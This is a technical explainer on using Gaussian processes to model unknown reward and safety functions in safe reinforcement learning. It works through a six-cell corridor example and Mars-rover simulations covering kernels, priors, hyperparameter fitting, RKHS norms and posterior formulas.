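# Gaussian-Process Models of Unknown Reward and Safety Functions in Reinforcement Learning

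## The problem: acting when reward and safety are both unknown

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do by acting and observing the results. Each situation the agent can enter gives it some amount of reward, and the agent tries to collect as much as possible over time. In physical settings, some situations are also dangerous, such as when a robot could tip over or a vehicle could get stuck in sand. An agent in a new environment may not know which situations are rewarding or which are dangerous, and it has to learn about both while already exposed to the danger. One family of methods uses Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that estimate an unknown quantity in every situation and how far off each estimate could be. The agent keeps one model for reward and another for safety, and updates both as measurements arrive.

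### States, actions and the discounted return

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that determines where each action leads from each state, and a reward function r. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

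Suppose an agent is in a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, where each cell is a state. The agent can stay where it is or move one cell left or right, except where a wall blocks it at either end. It has visited cells 0 and 1 without harm and taken imperfect readings of reward and safety there. It has never entered the other four.

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
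| Visited | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Moves from cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

To compare policies, we add up the rewards along each one's path, multiplying a reward τ steps ahead by γ^τ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. With γ = 0.9, staying forever in a cell with reward 0.5 yields a total of 5. If cell 5 had a reward of 1 and the cells on the way had almost none, moving from cell 1 to cell 5 and staying there would yield about 7, so moving would be better. The agent cannot calculate this total because it does not know r(5), and it also does not know whether it would survive the walk.

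Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, put both kinds of ignorance into one problem. Besides r there is a safety function g, which assigns a number to every state, and a threshold h. The agent looks for the policy that solves

maximise r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …  subject to g(sₜ) ≥ h at every step t.

The agent knows h and the deterministic transition rule, but it does not know r or g. In the corridor, h = −0.5, so a cell with g = −0.4 is safe and a cell with g = −0.6 is not.

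Assuming known transitions is less restrictive for a robot on unfamiliar ground if the safety function captures the uncertainty about the terrain. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) takes this approach. Its simulated Mars rover plans as if the planet were flat and every neighbouring square were reachable. The unknown safety function represents whatever could go wrong on the way, such as a slope too steep to climb.

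### A limit on every state, or a limit on the total

Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning instead limits expected cumulative cost, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count among the most popular formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Each step incurs some safety cost, and the total, averaged over many runs, must stay below a budget. Suppose wrecking a rover costs 1 and the budget is 0.05. A policy that wrecks the rover on one mission in 25 has an expected cost of 0.04, so it satisfies the limit. The per-state constraint rules out the same policy because some of its paths pass through a state with g below h.

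The two kinds of limit are still related. The chance of entering any unsafe state during a run cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit on the expected count also limits the chance. The converse is false, since a policy that gets stuck in an unsafe state for 50 steps, but only in one run out of a hundred, has a 0.01 chance of entering an unsafe state and an expected count of 0.5. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that a suitable choice of cost can imply a bound on the probability of leaving the safe region, though the two formulations are not equivalent.

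Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* that methods built on expected cost typically ensure safety only for the final policy, after training. This limitation comes from the usual algorithms, not from the form of the constraint. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) keep an expected-cost budget and prove that, with high probability, every training episode stays within it. They insist on this because an agent may perform poorly while it learns but may not be unsafe.

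When g is unknown, nobody can guarantee the per-state constraint with certainty. Wachi and Sui prove that, under their assumptions, the agent satisfies it jointly over all steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses the failure probability δ. Authors call both the per-state and the expected-cost problem a "constrained Markov decision process", so readers have to check which constraint a paper uses.

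### Why the data must come from acting

Planetary rovers are the standard motivating example. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) describes how NASA drove its Mars rovers at the time. At the end of each Martian day, the rover took panorama images and sent them to Earth, where operators marked scientific targets and hazards and planned the next day's path, typically less than 100 metres long. They could not have planned the route before launch, because the detailed images did not exist until the rover had landed and taken them. The reward is also unknown in advance, because nobody knows the scientific value of a rock outcrop until something has gone close enough to look.

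A rover that did this work by itself would therefore have to collect its own data by driving. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not limit the number of failures during learning, which is harmless in a computer game, but a rover that slides into a crater can't collect any more data.

The task is possible only under two assumptions. The first is that the agent starts with a set of states it knows to be safe. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" without one, since even the first action could be unsafe. A single safe state is enough if it has an action that leads back to it.

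The agent also needs some regularity in g, meaning that similar states have similar safety values. If g could jump arbitrarily from one cell to the next, the agent could learn nothing about cell 2 from a thousand readings in cells 0 and 1. The assumption is often reasonable for a rover. Wachi and colleagues remark in the 2018 paper that a rover whose wheels slip badly in one place will probably slip badly a metre further on. They set aside hazards that are simply present or absent, such as rocks and cliffs. This is a real restriction, because a slope sensor cannot detect a cliff ahead if the ground is level right up to the edge.

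Even when both assumptions hold, they limit what the agent can achieve. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, argue that no safe method can be expected to find the best option overall. The fair benchmark is the best option the agent can reach from its starting set through options it can establish as safe. If cell 3 of the corridor is unsafe, the agent can never reach cells 4 and 5, even if they are safe and highly rewarding. It also matters whether the agent can return. Turchetta and colleagues tested their rover on terrain that includes a crater it can enter but not leave. The corridor has no such trap, because the agent can reverse every move.

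### Gaussian processes, uncertainty and noise

An ordinary Gaussian distribution describes one unknown number by a mean and a variance. A Gaussian process (GP) does the same for an entire unknown function. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, define it as a collection of random variables, one for each point, any finite number of which are jointly Gaussian. The corridor has six unknown values, g(0) to g(5), so its GP has a mean and a variance for each cell and a covariance for each of the 15 pairs of cells. A function called the kernel gives the variances and covariances.

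The covariances let the agent learn about states it has not visited. If the values in cells 1 and 2 have a high covariance, a higher-than-expected reading in cell 1 raises the estimate for cell 2 and reduces its uncertainty. Srinivas and colleagues illustrate this with temperatures from 46 sensors in a building, where nearby sensors give strongly correlated readings. After any set of measurements with Gaussian noise, the updated distribution is still a GP, and closed-form formulas give its mean and standard deviation at every state.

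To judge whether a cell is safe, the agent needs the standard deviation of its belief as well as the mean. Suppose its belief about an unvisited cell is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its best guess, 0, is above the threshold of −0.5, but the probability that the true value is below the threshold is about 31 percent. An agent that used only its best guess would ignore this risk.

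This uncertainty about the function differs from measurement noise. In each visited state the agent observes a reading y = g(s) + n, where n is random measurement error. The value g(s) is fixed, and the agent is uncertain about it only because it has more to learn. This uncertainty shrinks as the agent gathers data, including data from neighbouring states, but taking more readings does not reduce the noise in a single reading.

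In the Mars simulations of Turchetta and colleagues, the terrain height at a given spot has a standard deviation of 10 metres before any data, and the noise in a height reading has a standard deviation of 0.075 metres. One reading therefore cuts the uncertainty about the height at that spot from 10 metres to roughly 0.075, but leaves it close to 10 for a spot far away. Four readings at the same spot would reduce the uncertainty there to about 0.04 metres, and no finite number would bring it to zero. The constraint applies to g(s), not to the reading, so a reading of −0.6 in a corridor cell does not prove that the cell is unsafe, nor does a reading of −0.4 prove that it is safe.

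With deterministic transitions, noise affects only the agent's readings. In the systems that Wendl and colleagues study, random disturbances also push the agent off course, and collecting more data does not remove this hazard.

### Opposite signs for reward and safety

With a mean and a standard deviation, the agent can be optimistic by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, or pessimistic by subtracting it. It is usually optimistic about r and pessimistic about g because mistakes about reward and safety have different consequences.

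Suppose the agent overestimates the reward in cell 5, and the way there is safe. It walks over, takes a reading, lowers its estimate and turns back, losing only a few steps. Acting on the overestimate produces the data that correct it. An agent that underestimates the reward stays away, takes no reading there and may go on being wrong. Srinivas and colleagues observe that a rule that always picks the highest mean tends to get stuck at a mediocre option in this way. Their rule picks the highest value of the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which leads the agent towards places that are either good or poorly known.

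For safety, the consequences are reversed. If the agent overestimates g(2), it enters cell 2 and discovers its error only as the damage occurs. If it underestimates g(2), it stays in cells 0 and 1 and can keep measuring there, which reduces its uncertainty about cell 2 because g is regular. Pessimism can still lose the agent a lot of reward, since, as Wachi and Sui note, the safest policy is often to stay put.

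The argument for optimism assumes that a low reward is merely disappointing, but in some problems it is harmful. Sui and colleagues consider choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where one unknown function measures both how well a pattern works and whether it is acceptable to try. A bad trial hurts the patient, so the purely optimistic rule of Srinivas and colleagues, which doesn't restrict what it samples, is unsuitable. Keeping r and g separate allows the agent to be bold about reward and careful about safety. The agent must then divide its time among exploring safety, exploring reward, and collecting the reward it already knows of.

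Prajapat and colleagues, whose agent must also learn the transitions, combine the two attitudes in a similar way. Every plan must be safe under all models that fit the data, but the agent aims for states that would be informative under at least one of them. If it ends up somewhere else, it learns from the discrepancy.

### How the method came together

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) dates the use of probabilistic models to optimise unknown functions to at least 1964. The work leading to the present problem starts with a 2010 conference paper by Srinivas and colleagues on bandit problems, in which every option is available in every round and there is no state to move through. Sui and colleagues added the safety threshold in 2015. Turchetta and colleagues added states, movement and the need to return in 2016,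 but their agent only mapped the safe region and did not pursue a reward. Wachi and colleagues gave the agent separate unknown functions for reward and safety in 2018, and in 2020 Wachi and Sui proved that the resulting policy comes close to the best safely achievable one.

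## Choosing the prior: kernel, noise level and what to model

Before the agent takes its first reading, the designer must decide which quantity the Gaussian process describes, how strongly its values at different states are correlated, what value to expect where there are no data, and how noisy the readings are. These choices make up the prior, and they matter a great deal for safety because the agent relies on the prior most in states it has not measured.

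### The quantity to model

The direct choice is to model the safety function itself with a GP. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) does this for a simulated solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole. In the simulation, safety is the brightness of the ground, which changes as the shadows move, so the kernel depends on time as well as position.

On Mars the danger is a steep slope, but elevation is easier to measure. Turchetta and colleagues and Wachi and Sui therefore put the GP on the elevation H and derive the slope from it. For Turchetta and colleagues, the safety of a step from s to s' is H(s) − H(s'), which is negative when the rover climbs. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian values is itself Gaussian, so this difference has a Gaussian distribution with

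mean = μ(s) − μ(s')

variance = k(s, s) + k(s', s') − 2k(s, s').

The slope is the difference divided by the step length. Once the rover has readings, the same formulas apply with the posterior mean and covariances.

Modelling elevation lets a single GP cover every direction of travel, including steps that are safe downhill and unsafe uphill. A constant error in altitude also cancels out of the difference in height between two points. But the derivation works only for quantities that are linear in the heights. The slope in a chosen direction is linear, but the slope in the steepest direction is the square root of a sum of squares, so it isn't Gaussian and the designer has to approximate its distribution.

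*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) modelled the heights of the squares in an earlier Mars simulation as independent Gaussian variables, so the height of one square gives no information about the others. The rover can learn about a distant square only by sensing it remotely.

### Lengthscale, prior variance and smoothness

Most kernels in this work depend only on the distance d between two states. The squared-exponential kernel is

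k(d) = v exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where v is the prior variance and ℓ the lengthscale. The Matérn family adds a smoothness parameter ν:

k(d) = v · [2^(1−ν) / Γ(ν)] · (√(2ν) d/ℓ)^ν · K_ν(√(2ν) d/ℓ),

where Γ is the gamma function and K_ν a modified Bessel function. The formula becomes simple when ν is a half-integer:

- ν = 1/2: k(d) = v exp(−d/ℓ)
- ν = 3/2: k(d) = v (1 + √3 d/ℓ) exp(−√3 d/ℓ)
- ν = 5/2: k(d) = v (1 + √5 d/ℓ + 5d²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 d/ℓ)

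As ν grows, the Matérn kernel approaches the squared-exponential. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the 2 in the squared-exponential's denominator, so its width parameter is √2 times the ℓ used here.

The prior variance v determines how far the function deviates from its prior mean. With v = 1, about 95 percent of values lie within 2 of the mean. The lengthscale ℓ determines how quickly the function varies. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) show in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* that, along a line, a zero-mean function drawn from a squared-exponential GP rises through zero once every 2πℓ units of distance on average. With ℓ = 2 cells, this happens about once every 13 cells, so a corridor of six cells will usually contain at most one hill or valley.

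The parameter ν determines how rough the function is. A Matérn function has k derivatives (in the mean-square sense) only if ν is greater than k. With ν = 1/2 it is continuous but has no slope anywhere, with ν = 5/2 it has two derivatives, and a squared-exponential function has derivatives of every order. For ℓ = 2 and v = 1, the kernels give these correlations:

| Cells apart | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
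| Squared-exponential | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The kernels agree at a distance of four cells and differ most at a distance of one, which matters for the agent's next step. If the agent knew g(1) exactly, the remaining standard deviation at cell 2 would be 0.47 under the squared-exponential kernel and 0.80 under the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2. Assuming too much smoothness is therefore riskier than assuming too little.

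Rasmussen and Williams report Michael Stein's objection that the squared-exponential kernel is unrealistically smooth for many physical processes. They add that with finite, noisy data it is hard to distinguish a Matérn kernel with ν = 7/2 from any smoother one. Stenger and colleagues find that comparisons of the two kernels in controller tuning have given ambiguous results, and recommend starting with either. In the corridor, r and g will both have a squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 2 and v = 1, the values Wachi and Sui chose for their synthetic grid world.

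### What the Mars settings imply about slope

For the Mars simulation, Wachi and Sui modelled elevation with a GP that had a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, a lengthscale of 15 metres and a prior variance of 100 m². They set the noise standard deviation to 0.075 metres, as Turchetta and colleagues had, and counted slopes above 25 degrees as unsafe. They modelled the reward with a separate GP that had a squared-exponential kernel, a lengthscale of 2 and a prior variance of 2.

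The elevation settings also fix a prior on slope. The heights of two points 1 metre apart have a correlation of 0.9963, so their difference has a variance of 200 × (1 − 0.9963) = 0.74 m². This gives a standard deviation of 0.86 metres, compared with 10 metres for each height alone. A 25-degree climb rises 0.47 metres per metre, so before any readings, the probability that a 1-metre step in a given direction climbs too steeply is about 29 percent. One elevation reading at each end of the step reduces the standard deviation of the slope to about 0.1.

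Rasmussen and Williams give a more general method. The derivative of a GP is also a GP, whose covariance is the original kernel differentiated once in each argument. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, the slope at a point has variance 5v/(3ℓ²), which is again 0.74 here. Halving the lengthscale would double the standard deviation of the slope. A designer can check a prior on elevation by comparing the slopes it implies with what geologists know about slopes in the region.

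The calculation also shows why ν = 1/2 would be a poor choice for terrain. With the same lengthscale and variance, the height difference over 1 metre would have a standard deviation of 3.6 metres, and the implied slope would increase without limit as the grid became finer.

### One model for each function, or a joint model

Wachi and Sui model the reward r and the safety function g separately, each with its own kernel. Stenger and colleagues describe the same practice in constrained tuning, where engineers usually add another GP for the constraint. Because the models are separate, reward readings have no effect on the safety estimate.

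A joint model allows them to have one. In the simplest version, both functions have the same spatial kernel k, and the covariance between them is

Cov[r(s), g(s')] = ρ k(s, s'),

where ρ, between −1 and 1, is the correlation between reward and safety at the same state. Suppose ρ = 0.6 and a distant camera image shows that r(2) is exactly 1, one standard deviation above its mean. With no other data, the belief about g(2) moves from mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8. The probability that cell 2 is below the threshold of −0.5 falls from 31 percent to about 8 percent.

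This helps only if ρ is right. On a planet where the most interesting rocks lie on steep ground, reward and safety would be negatively correlated. If the true ρ were −0.6, the same image would imply a 55 percent chance that cell 2 is unsafe, but the agent would estimate 8 percent. It cannot easily detect the mistake, because its readings come from the safe region, where reward and safety may be related differently than elsewhere.

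A joint model is most useful when reward data come from places where nobody has measured safety. If the agent measures both functions in every cell it visits and there is no noise, the reward readings add nothing to the safety estimate under this model, because the safety readings already contain the same information. Without good evidence about ρ, separate models are the more cautious choice, since the safety guarantee then doesn't depend on any assumption about reward.

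### Prior mean and noise

Far from any data, the estimate returns to the prior mean. Most papers set this mean to zero "without loss of generality", which is true if the designer first subtracts a known mean function from the readings. Of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, only three report a mean other than zero or a constant.

For ordinary tuning they recommend rescaling the readings to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This can be dangerous in safe exploration, because the early readings all come from states that the designer already knew to be safe. Suppose the agent's safety readings are 0.6 in cell 0 and 0.5 in cell 1, which have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.05. After rescaling, the threshold of −0.5 lies 21 prior standard deviations below the mean, and every cell in the corridor appears safe before the agent has looked at it. The designer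 has to set the scale of the prior from knowledge about the whole range of g, including its unsafe values. In the corridor example, the prior mean stays at 0 and the prior variance at 1.

The usual noise model is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere. Its main advantages are that it has a single parameter and keeps the formulas exact. If the designer sets the noise too low, the agent trusts each reading too much, and if it is too high, the agent takes more readings than it needs. Unlike the lengthscale, the noise variance is easy to measure safely. Stenger and colleagues suggest repeating an initial measurement several times before starting. In the corridor, the noise standard deviation is 0.1, and if the noise is Gaussian, 20 readings in cell 0 would estimate it to within about 16 percent (one standard error).

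### Fitting the settings to the readings

If the designer doesn't know the lengthscale or the variances, the agent can estimate them from its readings. The standard criterion is the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the readings averaged over all functions that the prior allows. For N readings y and a prior mean of zero, its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + σₙ²I) − (N/2) log 2π,

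where K holds the prior covariances between the measured states, σₙ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, describes it as a data-fit term plus a complexity penalty. The first term is higher when the readings are unsurprising under the prior. The second is higher for priors that allow less variety among functions, which typically means longer lengthscales. The third is a constant.

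The corridor's two safety readings give the following values:

| Lengthscale | Data fit | Complexity term | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.27 | 0.00 | −1.84 | −2.11 |
| 2 | −0.18 | 0.71 | −1.84 | −1.31 |
| 20 | −0.37 | 1.89 | −1.84 | −0.32 |

The fit is best at ℓ = 2, but the total is higher at ℓ = 20 and keeps rising as ℓ grows without limit, because a completely flat function would produce two similar readings in neighbouring cells. Setting ℓ = 20 would reduce the standard deviation at cell 5, four cells beyond the nearest reading, to 0.22, compared with 0.98 at ℓ = 2, so the agent would be confident about that cell on almost no evidence.

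Stenger and colleagues warn that maximum likelihood can do poorly with few observations. They suggest putting a prior on the settings, called a hyperprior, and maximising the product of the hyperprior and the marginal likelihood. A hyperprior might exclude lengthscales above 4 cells. They also cite good results from pushing the fit towards long lengthscales in problems with many dimensions. This suits optimisation, where a wrong prediction wastes one trial. In safe exploration, the hyperprior should favour short lengthscales, because erring towards long ones is dangerous.

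Software usually maximises the marginal likelihood by following its gradient. *Gaussian Processes*, the guide to the software library scikit-learn, warns that this search can settle on a solution that explains the data as mostly noise, even when a better one exists. It recommends repeating the search from several starting points.

Some designers fix the settings in advance instead. Turchetta and colleagues chose a lengthscale of 14.5 metres and report that they had to tune the settings to get both safety and satisfactory exploration at their grid's resolution. Such tuning requires terrain where failures do no harm, such as a simulation.

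### Priors from earlier data or simulation

A designer with a simulator or data from a similar system can do better than a zero mean and a guessed lengthscale. Stenger and colleagues describe several ways to do this in their 2026 review. Engineers have used a simulator's output as the prior mean, or chosen among several simulated means according to how well each matched the real system. One group used the posterior mean from one robot as the prior mean for a slightly different robot. Others built the kernel from simulations, so that two controllers count as similar if they behave similarly in simulation, and one such project reduced the search from 50 parameters to 2. Moldovan and Abbeel had earlier used smoothed measurements from orbit as prior information about terrain heights.

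These methods mostly aim to find a good controller in fewer trials. When the same data inform a safety function, the designer also has to model the error in the simulator:

g(s) = g_sim(s) + e(s),

where g_sim is the simulated safety value and e has a zero-mean GP of its own. Suppose the simulator gives 0.8 for cell 4. If e has a standard deviation of 0.3, the value two standard deviations below the mean is 0.2, so the agent would judge cell 4 safe without a single real reading nearby. If the standard deviation is 1, that value is −1.2 and the agent would need more data. The whole judgement depends on a number that the simulator cannot supply. The designer can estimate it only by comparing simulation with reality, and preferably in unsafe places as well as safe ones, because a simulator may be accurate on gentle ground and wrong about loose sand.

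### The RKHS norm

The safety proofs of Turchetta and colleagues and of Wachi and Sui do not require g to be random. They require it to be simple enough relative to the kernel, and the measure of simplicity is the norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Kanagawa and colleagues build this space from weighted sums of kernels. If

f(s) = a₁k(s, s₁) + … + aₙk(s, sₙ),

its squared norm is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(sᵢ, sⱼ) over all pairs i and j. The RKHS consists of all such sums and their limits. When there are finitely many states and K is invertible, the squared norm is simply fᵀK⁻¹f, where f is the list of the function's values.

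In the corridor, cells 0 and 1 have a covariance of 0.88. Restricted to these two cells, a function with the value 1 in both has weights of 0.53 and 0.53 and a norm of 1.03. A function with the values 1 and −1 needs weights of 8.5 and −8.5 because the two kernels nearly cancel, and its norm is 4.13. Both functions are equally large, but the second changes much faster than is typical under this kernel. With a lengthscale of 0.5, its norm would be only 1.52, so a limit B on the norm can be interpreted only for a stated kernel.

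The norm also limits how much the function can change between two states. As Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, show, the change is at most the norm times a distance that depends only on the kernel. For a kernel with prior variance 1, this gives

|g(s) − g(s')| ≤ B √(2 − 2k(s, s')).

Between neighbouring cells of the corridor, the square root is 0.48. If B were 2 and the agent knew that g(1) was exactly 0.5, then g(2) would be at least −0.47, and cell 2 would be safe.

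### Drawn from the process, or bounded in norm

We can justify using a GP by assuming either that g is a sample from the GP prior or that g is a fixed function whose norm is at most B. In the second case, the GP is "only an aid to algorithm design", as Chowdhury and Gopalan put it, and is not meant to describe how g arose.

A probability of 95 percent means different things under the two assumptions. If g is a draw from the prior, the 95 percent is an average over both the noise and the environments that the prior allows, so the agent could fail almost always on a few unusual planets and still meet the guarantee. If g has a bounded norm, the 95 percent refers only to the noise and holds for every function within the bound. This suits a rover that will explore only one planet, but the designer has to supply the bound B, and no finite set of readings can confirm it because g may vary sharply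 where the agent has not taken readings. Covering the worst function also tends to widen the interval.

Neither assumption implies the other. Kanagawa and colleagues explain that a function drawn from the GP lies outside the RKHS with probability one when the RKHS is infinite-dimensional. Under suitable conditions, the draw does lie in a slightly larger space that includes rougher functions. *Scale estimation and rate-unbiasedness for Gaussian processes under smoothness misspecification* (2021) derives the first fact from a 1973 theorem of M. F. Driscoll. For N points and a draw from the same kernel, the theorem's test quantity equals N, which is also the expected squared norm of the draw at those points.

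On a finite grid, every function has a finite norm if K is invertible, but a typical draw from the prior can still have a norm larger than B. On the six-cell corridor, a typical draw has a norm of about √6, or 2.4. Dividing the same corridor into 600 cells would raise this to about 24. A value of B that is more than large enough for a coarse grid can therefore be far too small for a fine one.

The two views still lead to much the same calculations. Kanagawa and colleagues show that, for noise-free readings, the posterior standard deviation at a state equals the largest error the estimate there can have for a function of norm 1. The standard deviation is therefore a meaningful measure of uncertainty even for someone who doesn't believe g is random.

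### Cliffs and isolated rocks

Smooth kernels give sudden jumps in g very little probability. Under the Mars settings, a 5-metre drop over 1 metre is nearly 6 prior standard deviations from level ground, so its prior probability is about three in a billion, far lower than the frequency of such cliffs on real planets.

The bounded-norm assumption excludes them too. In the corridor, a fall of 1 between neighbouring cells requires a norm of at least 2.1. If the cells were a tenth as wide, the same fall between neighbours would require a norm of at least 20, and this minimum would grow without limit as the grid became finer.

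An isolated rock causes a different problem, because it may fit between two readings. With a lengthscale of 15 metres, level readings on either side make the agent confident that the ground between them is level, even if there is a rock there. Even a reading of the rock itself may not help if the designer has chosen a heavy-tailed noise model. Such models, which Stenger and colleagues describe as a way to handle outliers, discount readings that disagree with their neighbours, as a reading of an isolated rock would.

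A shorter lengthscale or a rougher kernel makes the agent more careful everywhere, including on safe, open plains. A non-stationary kernel, whose covariances depend on location as well as distance, can allow for sudden changes near a crater rim, but only if the rim is already mapped. For unmapped hazards of this kind, the rover needs a sensor that detects them directly, such as a camera that recognises rocks and edges, and a rule that excludes the squares containing them, whatever the GP predicts.

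## Computing the posterior mean and variance

Once the designer has fixed the kernel and the noise level, two formulas give the agent's estimate at every state. For N readings, collected in a list y, the posterior mean and variance at a state s are

μ(s) = k(s)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k(s).

The matrix K of prior covariances, the noise variance σₙ² and the identity matrix I are the same as in the marginal likelihood. The list k(s) holds the prior covariances between s and each measured state. The formulas assume a prior mean of zero, so if the designer has subtracted a known mean from the readings, the agent adds it back to the estimate.

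### Conditioning a joint Gaussian

In *Regression*, the second chapter of their textbook, Rasmussen and Williams obtain these formulas from the standard rule for conditioning a Gaussian distribution. The rule takes a few lines to derive.

Under the prior, the unknown value g(s) and the agent's readings are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Each reading is a function value plus independent noise, so the readings have covariance matrix K + σₙ²I. The noise variance appears only on the diagonal because different readings have independent noise, even when they come from the same cell. The noise is also independent of g, so the covariances between g(s) and the readings are k(s).

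Now split g(s) into a weighted sum of the readings and a remainder, g(s) = wᵀy + e, and choose the weights so that e has zero covariance with every reading. This requires k(s) − (K + σₙ²I)w = 0, so

w = (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k(s).

Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the readings contain no information about e. Once the agent knows y, wᵀy is a known number and e still has mean zero, so the posterior mean is wᵀy. The posterior variance is the original variance of e, k(s, s) − wᵀ(K + σₙ²I)w.

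The same argument for two states at once gives their posterior covariance:

c(s, s') = k(s, s') − k(s)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k(s').

The posterior is therefore also a GP, with mean μ and kernel c. Its variance measures uncertainty about the function value, so the agent adds the noise variance σₙ² to get the variance of the next reading.

### The corridor after two readings

From here on, the corridor's safety readings are 1.0 in cell 0 and 0.8 in cell 1, which replace the values used earlier to illustrate fitting. The kernel is still squared-exponential with lengthscale 2 and prior variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.01. The covariance between neighbouring cells is 0.882, so

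K + σₙ²I = [1.01, 0.882; 0.882, 1.01], and its inverse is [4.186, −3.657; −3.657, 4.186].

Cell 2 has a covariance of 0.607 with cell 0 and 0.882 with cell 1. Multiplying these by the inverse gives weights of −0.689 and 1.476, so the estimate is −0.689 × 1.0 + 1.476 × 0.8 = 0.492. The variance is 1 − (−0.689 × 0.607 + 1.476 × 0.882) = 0.116, so the standard deviation is 0.340.

The agent has also read rewards of 0.2 in cell 0 and 0.3 in cell 1. The reward model has the same kernel and noise variance, so the weights are the same and only the readings differ.

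| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mean | 0.987 | 0.803 | 0.492 | 0.222 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| Reward mean | 0.203 | 0.295 | 0.305 | 0.234 | 0.135 | 0.060 |
| Standard deviation (both) | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.340 | 0.678 | 0.896 | 0.979 |

The negative weight on cell 0 means the model extrapolates the trend. Safety fell from 1.0 to 0.8, so the estimate for cell 2 is even lower. Further out, the means return to the prior mean of zero, and by cell 5 the standard deviation is almost back to its prior value of 1.

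The readings can change the sign of a correlation. The values of g at cells 0 and 2 had a prior correlation of 0.61, but their posterior correlation is −0.21. Because g(1) is nearly fixed between them, a smooth function that is lower than expected on one side tends to be higher than expected on the other.

The standard deviations are the same for safety and reward because y does not appear in the variance formula. They depend on where the agent measured and how noisy the readings are, but not on the values it read. As Srinivas and colleagues observe, a rule that always measures the most uncertain point does not use the readings, so one could work out its whole route in advance. A safe explorer's route cannot be worked out in advance, because the readings determine which cells it may enter.

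### Two meanings of σ

The papers define σ differently, which matters to readers implementing these formulas. Turchetta and colleagues define σ(s) as the posterior variance but then build their interval by adding and subtracting multiples of σ(s), which is correct only if σ(s) is the standard deviation. Wachi and Sui do the same. Srinivas and colleagues write σ² for the variance, as here.

Code that followed the first definition literally would use the variance, 0.116, for cell 2 instead of the standard deviation, 0.340, and its interval would be about a third of the correct width. For the Mars elevations, the interval would be too wide in unexplored places, because the prior variance is 100 m² and the standard deviation is only 10 metres. The mistake is visible in the units, since square metres can't be added to metres.

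Chowdhury and Gopalan also write λ where the other papers write the noise variance. In their analysis, λ is a parameter of the algorithm and need not equal the variance of the real noise.

### The Cholesky procedure

Programs do not usually compute the inverse matrix. Rasmussen and Williams recommend the Cholesky factorisation, which is faster and numerically more stable. It writes K + σₙ²I as LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular, meaning that it has only zeros above the diagonal. Solving equations with a triangular matrix is easy, because the first equation has one unknown, the second adds one more, and so on. The procedure is:

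1. Factorise K + σₙ²I = LLᵀ.
2. Solve Lz = y for z, then Lᵀα = z for α.
3. For each state s, compute the mean k(s)ᵀα.
4. For each state s, solve Lv = k(s) for v and compute the variance k(s, s) − vᵀv.

In the corridor, L = [1.005, 0; 0.878, 0.489] and the safety readings give α = (1.260, −0.309). For cell 2, v = (0.604, 0.721), so the posterior variance 1 − 0.604² − 0.721² is again 0.116. The log determinant in the marginal likelihood is twice the sum of the logs of L's diagonal entries, so it takes almost no extra computation.

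According to Rasmussen and Williams, the factorisation takes N³/6 operations and solving each triangular system takes N²/2. With N = 1,000 readings, the factorisation takes about 170 million operations. Each further state then takes about 1,000 operations for its mean and 500,000 for its variance, so an agent that needs the variance at every state must do far more computation than one that needs only the mean.

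### Adding one reading

The agent does not have to start again after each reading. Because the posterior is itself a GP, the agent can treat it as the prior for the next reading. With a single new reading y at a state x, the matrix to invert is just the number σ²(x) + σₙ², and the formulas become

μ_new(s) = μ(s) + c(s, x) · (y − μ(x)) / (σ²(x) + σₙ²)

c_new(s, s') = c(s, s') − c(s, x) · c(s', x) / (σ²(x) + σₙ²).

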